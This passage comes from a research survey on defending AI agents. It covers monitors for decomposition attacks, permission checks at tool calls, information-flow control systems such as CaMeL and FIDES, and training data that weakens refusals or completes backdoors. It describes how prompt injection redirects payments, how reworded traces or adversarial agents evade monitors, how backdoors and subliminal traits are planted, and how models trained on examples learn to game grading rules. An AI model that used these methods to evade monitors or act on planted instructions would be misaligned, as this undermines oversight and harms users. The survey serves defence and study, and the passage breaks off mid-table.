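Many of these early flags would still have stopped the attack, so the timing scores understate how useful the monitors are. The traces that end in refusal show the drawback of flagging early. When the agent refused at the point where it would otherwise have committed its first harmful act, monitors that judged actions still flagged 28% to 48% of the traces with most models. Those flags prevented no harm, because the agent was about to refuse anyway. The content monitor also gave the refusal itself a suspicion score between 8.0 and 9.3 out of 10 with nearly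 every model. It apparently treats an agent's explanation that a task looks like fraud as confirmation of the fraud.

The data are artificial in ways that might affect all these results. A single Gemma model completed every trace and invented the output of every tool. For the decomposition traces, it was also given the attacker's goal, which could have left clues that real traces would lack. Detection hardly changed when the researchers regenerated 50 traces without the goal, but this rules out only one kind of clue. Language models also labelled the first harmful commitment in decomposition traces. When a second model labelled 40 traces, it chose exactly the same message in 67.5% of them.

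The 10% limit on false positives is also loose. With a 2% limit, five of the six main results for Gemma had no usable threshold.

The traces were also fixed, so attackers could not react to the monitor. In a small experiment, a language model reworded parts of 40 traces of each kind to avoid detection, without changing the agent's actions. It succeeded on at most five of the 40 traces of any kind. Pramod and colleagues contrast this with SLEIGHT-Bench, a test in which the agent itself is the adversary and chooses its actions to avoid suspicion. There, a monitor running on Claude Opus 4.6 failed every time to catch 20 of the 40 attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%.

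### Least privilege at the tool call

A permission check avoids some of this uncertainty because it doesn't estimate how malicious an action looks. Li and Zhao propose putting the check at the tool call, after the model has named a tool and its arguments but before anything runs. A program outside the model compares the call with the permissions granted and with the source of the instruction behind it, then allows the call, narrows it or refers it to a person.

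For the finance manager's order, the grant might allow one email to the auditor's address with the quarterly figures attached. The program would check the tool, the recipient, the attachment and the number of messages already sent. It would block an email with the whole finance folder attached, however good the model's reason. If the manager had asked only for a summary of the inbox, the grant would not allow any email, and the program would block the tool call even if the model obeyed a stranger's instruction to forward the figures.

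The owner can write part of that grant of authority as standing rules, such as which folders are confidential and which payments need approval. The part that depends on the task has to come from the user's request, and few people will write a formal policy for every email they want sent. A model could draft the policy, but then the check is only as good as the model's reading of the request. Li and Zhao list as open problems how to specify authority for open-ended tasks and how much of it a system can safely infer. They also leave open how an agent should pass authority to other agents it starts.

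Zhang and Jiang report test results for a working checker called Nous. Its first layer has 46 fixed rules about the owner's resources, known dangerous patterns and forbidden actions. A language model then judges the less obvious cases, and six further rules inspect files and sequences of tool calls. On AgentHarm, a test in which users ask agents to commit crimes, the full system blocked all 176 harmful tasks and none of the 176 harmless ones.

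The fixed rules blocked one of AgentDojo's 27 injected tasks, and adding the language model raised this to four, or 14.8%. A general-purpose language model with no special rules or examples caught 59.3%. Zhang and Jiang attribute the difference to their rules, which they had written for particular tools and commands and which did not carry over to AgentDojo's email and banking tools. The six further rules did not improve detection on these tasks, although they had raised detection of hijacked agents from 43.3% to 93.3% on the researchers' own benchmark.

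This poor result is not strong evidence against least privilege, because Nous mostly looked for known kinds of bad action and did not have the user's request. It could not check whether a payment went to the person the user had named, so a transfer of a plausible amount looked legitimate. Zhang and Jiang estimate that access to the user's goal could raise the share blocked to 40–60%. Simply adding the goal to the text that the checker read was not enough, however, because the checker needed a structured comparison between the goal and the action.

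Fixed rules run quickly. The first layer of Nous took a median of 0.055 milliseconds per check, and the system blocked two of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks. Calls to a language model cost more, so Nous skips them for trivial actions, which cuts their cost by about 70%. The larger burden is likely to be writing rules for each set of tools and updating them when the tools or the company's policies change.

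Even a well-written policy would miss some failures. In one AgentDojo task, planted advertising appears in the agent's description of a hotel, and there is no tool call to check. Other attacks combine permitted steps, such as reading a confidential file and later sending a message. Blocking the read would interfere with ordinary work, so the program enforcing the policy has to detect that the message contains something from the file.

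The values in a permitted call can also be wrong. If a stranger's message has led the assistant to change the auditor's address in the contact list, an email to "the auditor" will match the policy and still go to the stranger. To block it, the program would need to know where the address came from.

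## Tracking where information came from

If a contact list recorded where each address came from, a program checking outgoing email could block messages to addresses that strangers had supplied. Information-flow control works this way, labelling data by source and secrecy and enforcing rules on where it may go.

### Denning's lattice

The method is much older than language models. In 1976 Denning, in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, gave it a mathematical form. Most access controls of the time decided who could open a file but did not follow the information afterwards, so a program with access to a secret could copy it into a file that anyone could read. Denning assigned a security class to every file, variable and user. The notation A → B means that information in class A may flow into class B, and the operator ⊕ gives the class of anything computed from two others. If a program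 computes a value from a₁, …, aₙ and stores it in b, the flow is secure only if

class(a₁) ⊕ … ⊕ class(aₙ) → class(b).

The classes form a lattice, so any two of them have a unique lowest class, given by the operator ⊕, into which information from both may flow. In a system with medical, financial and criminal records, for example, a report that draws on a medical and a financial record may go only into files cleared for both. A sequence of secure steps is itself secure, so the system can check one step at a time.

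The same rule works for integrity, meaning whether data can be trusted. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a secrecy label as the set of people allowed to read the data and an integrity label as the set of people who could have written it. When two items are combined, the result's readers are only the people allowed to read both, but its possible writers are everyone who could have written either. If the manager and the auditor may read the quarterly figures, and the manager and a payroll clerk may read the salaries, only the manager may read a summary of both. If a stranger could have written either document, the stranger could have influenced the summary.

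Many systems use only two integrity labels, trusted and untrusted. Anything computed partly from untrusted data is untrusted, or "tainted". These systems attach labels at sources, such as an inbox or a web page, and check them at sinks, which are actions that can do harm, such as a payment or an outgoing email.

### Paying an invoice

Suppose a finance manager tells an agent to pay the cleaning company's latest invoice, which is in the inbox. The system labels the manager's order trusted. The agent opens the email, and since anyone can send an email, its text enters as untrusted. A model then extracts the account number. The number depends on both the order and the email, so

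label(account number) = trusted ⊕ untrusted = untrusted.

The agent calls the payment tool with this number as the recipient. The company's policy requires a trusted recipient, so the tool rejects the call or shows the manager the number and asks for approval.

The check doesn't depend on whether the email looks suspicious, so it stops even a perfectly worded fraudulent invoice, but it also stops a genuine one. To pay genuine invoices without asking each time, the company needs a trusted source for account numbers, such as a supplier register that only finance staff can change. If the agent looks the number up there, the recipient is trusted and the payment can go through.

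The payment amount is harder to take from a trusted source, because it normally comes from the invoice. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a policy that forbids a payment if either the recipient or the amount is tainted. An agent under that policy could never pay an amount it had read in an email. A company might instead accept an untrusted amount below a fixed limit, or have the agent take the amount from a purchase order.

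### Separating planning from reading

The example assumes that the agent decided to make a payment because the manager asked for one. But if the model that chooses the agent's actions has read the email, the email may have influenced that decision too. A strict system would have to treat everything the model did after reading it as untrusted.

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed dividing the work between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes data between them. To summarise an email, the privileged model tells the controller to fetch it and store it under a name such as $VAR1. The quarantined model then summarises $VAR1, the controller stores the summary as $VAR2, and the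 privileged model tells the controller to display $VAR2. The privileged model works only with the names, so an instruction in the email can't reach it.

Willison called this solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use. Researchers at Google DeepMind later pointed out a security flaw, which is that the pattern protects the choice of steps but not the values those steps use. In the invoice example, the privileged model would plan the right steps, but text in the email could make the quarantined model return an attacker's account number, and the controller would then pay the attacker.

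### CaMeL

DeepMind's remedy, CaMeL, adds data labels to the two-model design. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that the privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. A custom interpreter runs the program and records which values derive from which others. Each value carries tags, called capabilities, that record its sources and who may read it. Before every tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that allows or denies the call based on the tool, its arguments and their tags.

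An attacker who controls an email can therefore change a value but not the plan, and a changed value can reach a tool only if the policy accepts values from that source. This protection assumes that the user's request is trustworthy and that the policies are correct. The DeepMind researchers acknowledge that prompt injection is "not fully solved", partly because somebody has to write and maintain the policies, and partly because users who must approve many exceptions may stop reading them.

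Planning in advance has practical drawbacks. The privileged model writes the program before any tool has run, so it needs the format of each tool's output beforehand. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, got reasonable results only after adding these formats to the tool descriptions in both of its benchmarks. It describes this as a modest, one-time task. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than lightweight defences that filter text or change the prompt.

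Researchers with competing systems have also measured how many AgentDojo tasks CaMeL completes. *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 48% of tasks with GPT-4o-mini, while the paper's own defence completed 69% and reduced attack success from 17% to 1%. The paper describes CaMeL's security as comparable. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) found that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the share of banking tasks it completed.

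Checking a written plan before it runs can avoid some of that wasted work. CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, converts the plan into a map of every path it could take and checks the map against the policies. For the invoice, the map would show that the account number comes from the quarantined model. The checker could reject the plan before the agent opened the inbox, and return the faulty path so that the planner could try the supplier register instead. The checker can also enforce rules about order, such as requiring approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. However, it may reject safe plans, because the map includes some paths that would never occur.

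### FIDES

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the planner choose its steps one at a time, as most agents do. It labels each value and the conversation as a whole. When a tool returns data, FIDES checks whether showing it to the planner would change the conversation's label. If so, it stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can still read trusted fields, such as the date of a bank transaction whose description a stranger wrote.

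The planner can pass a variable to a tool, have a quarantined model answer a question about it, or open it. Opening an untrusted variable makes the conversation untrusted from then on. FIDES then checks each tool call against a policy, and Costa and colleagues describe two basic ones. The first covers consequential actions such as payments. If ℓ₀ is the label on the decision to call the tool and ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ are the labels on its arguments, the call may proceed only if

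ℓ₀ ⊕ ℓ₁ ⊕ … ⊕ ℓₙ = trusted.

The second covers secrecy and lets the agent send data only if every recipient is allowed to read it. Policies can also treat arguments differently. For a message, the recipient might have to be trusted, while the body can contain untrusted text from a web search.

Costa and colleagues prove that this kind of tracking can enforce "explicit secrecy", meaning that no secret flows directly to where it is forbidden. The proof doesn't cover what an outsider could infer from the agent's choice of actions. They considered a stronger guarantee too restrictive, because it would essentially ban any publicly visible action after the agent called a tool that might read a secret.

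The original *AgentDojo* (2024) combined its tasks with planted instructions to make 629 security tests. Costa and colleagues used a version with 36 planted instructions and ran GPT-4o with three planners. The basic planner reads everything, while the variable-passing planner hides untrusted data and can never inspect it. The table shows how many attacks succeeded and the share of tasks completed when there was no attack. The average weights the four areas equally.

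| Planner | Policy checks | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Basic | Off | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% |
| Basic | On | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% |
| Variable passing | On | 0 | 48.0% | 44.0% | 56.3% | 35.2% | 45.9% |
| FIDES | Off | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 60.6% |
| FIDES | On | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% |

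With the checks on, FIDES's completion rate was 8 percentage points higher than the basic planner's, the comparison Costa and colleagues emphasise, but 34 points lower than that of an agent with no protection. Part of that loss came from GPT-4o's trouble with variables. With OpenAI's reasoning model o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, and newer models would probably do better still. Other failures were intended. In about 43% of the banking and Slack tasks, the right steps depend on data that the agent finds along the way, and some of these tasks tell the agent to follow instructions in a file. The policy is supposed to stop the agent from doing so if a stranger could have written the file.

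The zeros in the table are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers labelled a field untrusted if any AgentDojo attack targeted it, but a company would have to label its data without knowing the attacks in advance. The researchers also excluded attacks that only changed the text of the agent's answer, since these did not alter its actions or leak secrets.

### Checking sources and effects at each call

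Wang, Li and Tian's system, AuthGraph, lets an agent read untrusted text, then checks where the agent got the values in its tool calls. It does this by comparing two graphs. The first, an authorisation graph, is produced by a planning model that is given only the user's request and the list of tools. It sets out which tools the task requires and which tool's output may supply each important argument. The second graph records what the agent did.

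In the AuthGraph example, a user asks for a flight and a hotel, and a hotel listing contains a false flight code. The agent tries to book a flight with that code. Booking a flight is part of the job, so a check on the tool alone would allow it. But the authorisation graph requires the code to come from the flight search, so the checker blocks the booking when it doesn't find the code in those results. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, AuthGraph reduced attack success from 40% to 1%, and the agent completed 76% of tasks. On AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, attack success fell from 39% to 2%, and the agent completed 51% of tasks.

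AuthGraph's 76% can't be compared directly with the 50% for FIDES, because the two groups ran different tests. Wang, Li and Tian put FIDES's completion rate at about 25%, well below any figure its developers report. AuthGraph also permits things that a strict integrity policy would block. The manager said the invoice was in the inbox, so the authorisation graph would probably list the email as the proper source for the account number. A false invoice in that email would then pass the check. The researchers explicitly exclude attacks that poison the authorised source.

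In *PACE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a system that, immediately before each tool call, checks both where information came from and what the call would do. It builds a graph of the routes by which secrets or untrusted text could have reached the call, and looks for the smallest cut that blocks the dangerous ones. Separately, it works out the call's effects and compares them with permissions derived from the user's request. The researchers explain why scanning a skill in advance can't replace these checks. Two mail skills may have identical code, so a code review can't distinguish them, even if one's instructions tell the model to fill in a template and the other's tell it to copy a password into the message.

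Across eight benchmarks and three families of models, PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in another 14. Its task completion rate was at most three percentage points below that of an undefended agent. When the researchers removed parts of the system in turn, they found that most of the security came from checking effects, so these results are only partly evidence for tracking origin. None of 30 attacks that adapted to the defence succeeded, but a sample that small is compatible with a true success rate as high as about 9.5%.

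The version in these tests also lacks PACE's full guarantee. The proof covers a strict version that preserves every cut and checks the final call again. The tested version could restore a call that the source check had blocked, or repair a call and run it without another check. That presumably helped it complete more tasks, and the completion figures don't apply to the strict version.

### Rewritten text and hidden influence

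PACE finds copied secrets by searching each call for registered values and fixed re-encodings of them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that paraphrasing, translating or splitting a value can defeat this search. Language models often paraphrase, so a tracker that looks for matching text will lose many labels. CaMeL and FIDES avoid the problem by labelling a model's whole output according to everything the model read, so rewording does not remove the labels.

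Untrusted text can also affect a choice without any of its words appearing in the result. Denning called this implicit flow. Suppose b starts at 1 and a program sets it to 0 only if a secret number a is 0. Anyone who then reads b learns whether a was 0, although the program never copied a. Similarly, an agent might pay one supplier before another because an email described the matter as urgent. Nothing from the email appears in the payment, and the decision happened inside the model, where there is no line of code to inspect.

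An agent can also reveal information by not acting. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) describe an attack in which someone asks an agent to clean up a page that mixes real and invented private records. The agent refuses to delete the real ones, and so reveals which records are real. The paper's defence, FlowSeal, labels records by owner and intercepts every attempt to write or share data. In tests with live Gmail and Notion accounts, leakage from this attack was 34.7% under an earlier defence and zero under FlowSeal. In the paper's other tests, leakage was at most 3.3% and the agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks. FlowSeal still relies on a language model to judge whether an output reveals a protected record, but that model does not see the attacker's conversation.

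*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which searches an agent's log after the run for hidden influence from untrusted text. To detect paraphrase, it compares the meaning of the untrusted text with that of the action. If it finds no match, it checks whether the agent would still have taken the action with the suspect text removed or replaced by something neutral. It also saves labels alongside the agent's memory, so it can connect a document the agent read on Monday with a report it writes on Thursday.

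Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios that they wrote. About 92% of the flows it reported were real, and it found 93.5% of the real flows. Its F1 score, which combines the two measures, was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for FIDES. The comparison probably understates FIDES, because Cai and colleagues tested it as a detector that looks for known paths between tools. In the design that Costa and colleagues describe, a planner that had read a poisoned search result would already carry an untrusted label, so the policy would block a consequential action whether or not the result had caused it. NeuroTaint identifies causes more precisely, but it works after the event, so it can't stop a payment.

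### Proving that the tracking has no gaps

CaMeL handles some implicit flows. If a plan sends an email only when an account balance is high, CaMeL treats sending as dependent on the balance and blocks it. Garby and colleagues found a case it misses. A variable starts as "yes", and the program changes it to "no" if the balance is low. CaMeL marks the variable secret only when the change happens. If the balance is high, the variable keeps its public label, and its value of "yes" reveals that the balance is high. Denning described this type of leak in 1976.

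Information can also leak outside the interpreter, because CaMeL runs plans inside an ordinary retry loop that does no tracking. A blocked plan can reveal one bit of information, that the policy blocked it, and a program could repeat this to extract a secret one bit at a time.

Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents, the LLMbda calculus, to close such gaps. Every value has a label, and every operation passes labels on, including when the agent runs code that a model wrote. They proved a form of noninterference, which means that changing the secret inputs does not change the probabilities of what an outsider observes. The same is true of the effect of untrusted inputs on trusted results. The theorem does not rule out leaks through whether a program finishes. A computer has checked the proofs, and they apply to the interpreter that calls the language model.

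An agent written in this language, with its policy checks always on, completed about as many of AgentDojo's banking tasks as CaMeL did with its checks off. Attacks succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 attempts. The test covered banking, just one of the benchmark's four areas, so it doesn't show how the agent would do on Slack tasks, where FIDES lost the most.

### Too many labels and too many exceptions

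The safest way to handle hidden influence is to assume that everything a model has read affects everything it does next, but this can keep the model from finishing its tasks. In the FIDES experiment, with the checks on, one untrusted message was enough to stop the basic planner from taking most later actions, and its completion rate on Slack tasks fell from 93.3% to 20.0%.

Some overblocking is unavoidable. For example, the checker in Denning and Denning's *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* (1977) rejects a safe program because it contains a forbidden step, even though the step can never run because its two conditions contradict each other. Denning and Denning cite a proof that no mechanism can reject all of a program's insecure runs and accept all the rest. For language models, Costa and colleagues mention a method that finds which messages influenced an answer and regenerates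 the answer from those alone, so that it inherits fewer labels.

Another option is to limit what the agent can do. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a paper by researchers at organisations including IBM, Google and Microsoft, which proposes designs that deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. A company that wants an agent only to pay registered suppliers may lose little under such limits, but someone who wants a general assistant would lose most of what they wanted.

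Designers can also add exceptions, and each one weakens the guarantee. FIDES can let a quarantined model answer a yes-or-no question about untrusted text and let the planner act on the answer, because one bit is too little to carry an instruction. Several answers together can carry more, and 27 are enough to convey an eight-digit account number, which has 100 million possible values. Even one answer may be enough to cause harm if the question is whether to pay. Costa and colleagues left this exception out of their AgentDojo tests, so the results don't show how much it would help or how often attackers could exploit it.

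They also suggest that a system might relabel a document as trusted once a prompt injection classifier has passed it. The system would then depend on the classifier to catch any injection in that document, and information-flow control was meant to remove that dependence. Asking the user has a similar weakness, since the manager's approval makes an untrusted account number acceptable even if the manager didn't check it.

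Garby and colleagues argue that exceptions should at least be easy to audit. In FIDES, a reviewer can't tell from a given run whether a value that passed through the yes-or-no route was harmless or a real leak. In the LLMbda calculus, a programmer must write an explicit command to raise a value's integrity, so a reviewer can find every such command in the code, but still has to judge whether each was wise. The researchers also proved that raising integrity doesn't weaken the secrecy guarantee, so mistakenly trusting an account number would not also let the agent send out the payroll.

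### What origin cannot settle

A correct label can still accompany a false value. A criminal might phone the finance department, pose as the cleaning company and persuade an employee to change the account number in the supplier register. The register is a trusted source, so the payment would pass the check. If the company also trusted emails from known suppliers, a criminal who broke into a supplier's mailbox could send a false invoice from the real address. An integrity label records who could have written something, but not whether the writer was honest or well informed. Records of who supplied a training example have the same limit.

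In their survey of agent records, Wang and colleagues distinguish what influenced an action from what justifies it. A false note in an agent's memory can cause a payment without being evidence that the company owes the money. To find such a case, an auditor needs both the note's history and the original contract or delivery record. The auditor also has to trust that history, but the survey found that few systems reported any protection against log tampering.

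Tracking origin is least useful when the user is the attacker. CaMeL and FIDES treat the user's messages as trusted because their purpose is to protect the user from other people's text. Willison noted in 2023 that this assumption fails if someone tricks a user into pasting hostile text, because the text is then labeled as the user's. In a decomposition attack, the attacker is the user and types every request, so the origin labels are correct but don't reveal the attack.

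## Training data that is harmless one example at a time

Information-flow labels can track a sentence from an email to a payment, but not through training. Training a model on the sentence adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The finished model has no record of which example led to which behaviour.

Suppose one training example shows an assistant forwarding the quarterly figures when a manager asks. Let θ be the model's parameters, z the example, and ℓ(θ; z) the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the response in the example. The gradient ∇ℓ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a simple training step of size η goes the opposite way:

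θ′ = θ − η∇ℓ(θ; z).

The company may care about a different behaviour, such as how readily the assistant sends documents to strangers. If φ(θ) measures that tendency, the step changes it by about

−η ∇φ(θ) · ∇ℓ(θ; z).

The change depends on how the two gradients align. Both gradients depend on θ, which depends on the model the company started with and the other examples in the dataset. The same example could therefore make one model more careless but not another. By the minimum-error argument, a classifier that reads only the example can't classify it correctly for both models.

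*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) estimated such effects in models fine-tuned on bad advice. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a smaller dataset. The rankings of the examples were similar across separate runs of the same model, with a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for advice about cars and sometimes negative for advice about careers or education.

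### How ordinary data weakens refusals

Fine-tuning a model on ordinary data can undo some of its safety training. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reports the effect of one pass through Alpaca, a popular collection of everyday instructions and answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers to harmful requests rose from 5.5% to 31.8%, and a small Llama 2 model's rate rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. Mixing in up to 1,000 examples of safe behaviour brought GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate down only to about 20%.

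*What is in Your Safe Data?* (2024) showed that a small part of a benign dataset can cause much of this damage. In *Follow the Gradient* (2026), Reddy, Abbas and colleagues reported that 100 benign examples selected by their gradients raised attack success to over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random ones. Many of the selected examples were lists or maths questions.

More recent models have the same weakness. In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 examples from Dolly, another everyday instruction dataset, which raised the attack success rate on one test from 11% to 80.5%. They also compared the internal activity of a fine-tuned Llama 3 model with the original's. The fine-tuned model still separated harmful requests from harmless ones, but was more inclined to comply with both.

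That account doesn't explain why models lose the inclination to refuse so easily. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several proposed reasons, including that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer, that it depends on a small share of the parameters, and that models tend to revert towards what they learned in their much larger initial training. These explanations are compatible, and under any of them, training on an example about an unrelated subject could disrupt the model's refusals.

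### Good answers that become bad habits

Fine-tuning on good answers can also teach a model a specific bad habit. For example, researchers should usually keep their data so that others can check it, but a mobile app that keeps its users' sensitive data may violate their privacy. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models carry advice over from the first setting to the second.

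GPT-5.6 Sol wrote about 1,000 training examples in each of three subjects, and the few that a judge model considered misaligned were removed. The first set covered selecting farm animals by sex, and its test questions were about treating people equally. The second recommended sharing or keeping data where that was appropriate, and its test questions were about private data. The third described real dangers, such as animals jumping from cliffs, and its test questions were about people's physical safety. The table shows the range of misaligned answers across two Llama and two Qwen models with three to eight billion parameters.

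| Test questions | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gender equality | 0.6–3.4% | 29.2–51.1% |
| Privacy | 0.2–2.4% | 11.9–31.2% |
| Physical safety, Qwen models | 6.3–6.9% | 17.0–18.3% |
| Physical safety, Llama models | 20.9–25.8% | 27.2–31.4% |

A reviewer would have been right to approve these examples, since their advice is sound. A general safety test of the finished model might also have missed the problem. No fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers more than 2% of the time on a standard set of questions for detecting broad misalignment.

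Bakman and colleagues trace the effect to how a model represents questions internally. If a layer of the model multiplies its input h by weights W, a training update ΔW changes the output by hΔW, so similar inputs lead to similar changes in output. The questions about research data and private data produced similar internal activity, and fine-tuning shifted both in similar directions. When the researchers made the two kinds of question less similar during training, misalignment fell in most cases. However, the models also fitted the training examples less well, with an average loss of 1.32 instead of 0.94, so part of the improvement may have come from learning less.

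The rates are probably higher than a typical company would see, because the researchers wrote the test questions to resemble the training examples in structure and vocabulary. Rewording the privacy questions reduced misalignment but did not eliminate it. The researchers also found 391 examples in Dolly that involve picking one option from a list, such as choosing which vehicle to avoid if you don't want a flat tyre. Models trained on these did worse on questions about choosing between groups of people than models trained on 391 random Dolly examples. These examples came from ordinary use, but the researchers had again matched the test questions to them.

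Adding as many as 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably help with privacy, but adding 50 examples of good answers about private data brought misalignment back to its original level. A developer could therefore prevent this failure with little extra data, but only after working out which other settings the training data might affect.

### Clean examples that complete a backdoor

A backdoor is a hidden behavior that a model shows only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a name. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which clean data made the backdoor work. People who worry about attackers planting backdoors usually expect clean data to dilute the poisoned examples, or at least to do no harm.

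In the main experiment, the researchers told the model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for prompts that mentioned a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of Qwen3-8B trained on these lists never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72.0% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

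Longer training doesn't explain the difference. When the researchers trained on the 5,000 lists alone for as many steps as the mixture had required, the model still gave no German answers. With 20 times as many poisoned lists and no clean ones, it answered in German at most 4.0% of the time.

Clarke and colleagues explain the result by what the model can learn from each dataset. In the poisoned lists, the number task and the name Michael always occur together, so either could account for the German-speaking model's influence. Training tends to link that influence to the task, which makes up more of the prompt, so the habit stays hidden in ordinary conversation, where there is no number task. The clean lists contain the same task without the influence, which leaves the name to account for it, and the name can appear in any conversation.

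They express this in a small regression model. Let nₚ be the number of poisoned examples, n꜀ the number of clean ones, and q how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The share of the trait that appears when someone uses the trigger in conversation is

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀)).

The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to connect the trait with the task and with the name. Connecting it with the name is much harder, so c is much larger than a. With the paper's illustrative values of 50 for a and 1,500 for c, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an L of about 3%. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task raises L to about 76%. If the clean examples are unrelated to the task, q is 0 and L stays at about 3%.

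The match with the observed 72% is not strong evidence for the formula, because Clarke and colleagues chose its constants for illustration. The formula also doesn't explain why another model, Gemma 3 4B, learned the habit from 50,000 or more poisoned lists with no clean data. But it correctly predicts that the kind of clean data matters, since replacing all the clean lists with Alpaca examples reduced the German answers to zero.

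The same effect appeared without any hidden signal from another model. An image classifier trained on 500 mislabelled digits, each with a white patch in the corner, misread 9.8% of other digits that carried the patch. Adding 9,000 clean images of the digits that had been mislabelled raised the error rate to 60.5%. Adding as many clean images of the other digits instead lowered it to 6.2%.

The experiment closest to a safety problem used examples in which an assistant games the rule for grading its work, under a system message telling it to do so. Developers sometimes add such a message in training so that the model will connect the bad behaviour with the message and behave well without it. Trained only on these examples, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers to general questions 6.7% of the time under that message. When four-fifths of the training examples were instead clean answers to similar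 tasks, the model gave misaligned answers 15.7% of the time under that message and 4.5% under an ordinary one. These are the peak rates in each run, and the increase from 6.7% to 15.7% is much smaller than the increase in the German experiment.

Adding clean data does not usually make poisoned data more effective. Clarke and colleagues cite earlier studies in which clean data weakened a backdoor or made no difference, and their own language experiments used two small models and data they had constructed. But their results undermine one plausible safety check, which is to train a test model on a suspicious batch by itself. Even if the developer found nothing wrong, adding the batch to the full dataset could still create a backdoor.

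### Traits that pass through unrelated text

The German experiment relies partly on subliminal learning, in which a "student" model acquires traits of the "teacher" model that wrote its training data, even though the data are unrelated to those traits. Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. In one of their experiments, students trained on number sequences from a teacher that favoured owls chose owls as their favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before the training.

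In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) tested ordinary sentences instead of numbers, which are unusual training data, and fixed the sentences' meaning in advance. They told the teacher model, GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved an animal, then had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects. A second model scored each paraphrase for accuracy, and the researchers kept only those scoring above 0.95 out of 1. They trained a student model on 10,000 of these and compared it with a student trained on paraphrases from a neutral teacher.

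The student's preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when its teacher loved dolphins, and the preference for eagles rose by 11.1 points in the corresponding test. Elephants and wolves gained less than three points each, and the result for owls was not statistically significant. When the dolphin-loving teacher paraphrased sentences that insulted dolphins, the student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points. Another judge rejected only about 1% to 2% of the accepted paraphrases, so errors in meaning are unlikely to explain such large effects, but no people checked the paraphrases.

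A theorem by Cloud and colleagues helps explain why the subject of the text matters so little. According to *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026), under this theorem, if the teacher and student started from the same model, a sufficiently small training step on any of the teacher's output moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's. The student can therefore pick up whatever distinguishes the teacher from that starting model, including traits the text never mentions.

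The theorem doesn't cover models that started out different, and early tests found almost no transfer between them. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found a form of transfer that does cross model families. They told a teacher model to favour a certain person, country or religion while it wrote short answers to ordinary instructions, and filtered out answers that hinted at the subject. With a Gemma 3 teacher and Ronald Reagan as the subject, the attack success rate was 74% for a Llama 3.1 8B student and 96% for Qwen3-14B, but only 6% for Gemma 4 12B. With Catholicism, the rates were 40%, 12% and 38%. Students trained on data from a neutral teacher scored zero.

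The researchers suspect that different models learn the same faint associations between wording and subject during their initial training. Open-ended prompts, which give a teacher more freedom in its wording, transferred the preference better than narrower ones, which supports this idea. The text may therefore contain clues to the subject that are too faint for a filter to find in one example. Gisler and colleagues made a similar point about an earlier version of this work. Their experiment controlled the meaning of the text more strictly, but it used the same model as teacher and student. The two studies leave it uncertain whether a trait can pass between different models when the meaning is fixed.

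### Deleting the harmful steps

If a teacher model's instructions affect everything it writes, removing the worst parts of its output may not help. Dixit (2026) tested this in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* with three datasets, each containing about 1,000 records of agents using tools. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the first, in which the agents sometimes did harmful things, such as shutting down another agent's process. It made the second by removing every harmful action from the first, and wrote the third to be benign from the start.

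Dixit fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on each dataset and measured how often it leaked confidential information in a simulated workplace.

| Training data | Leaked information |
|---|---:|
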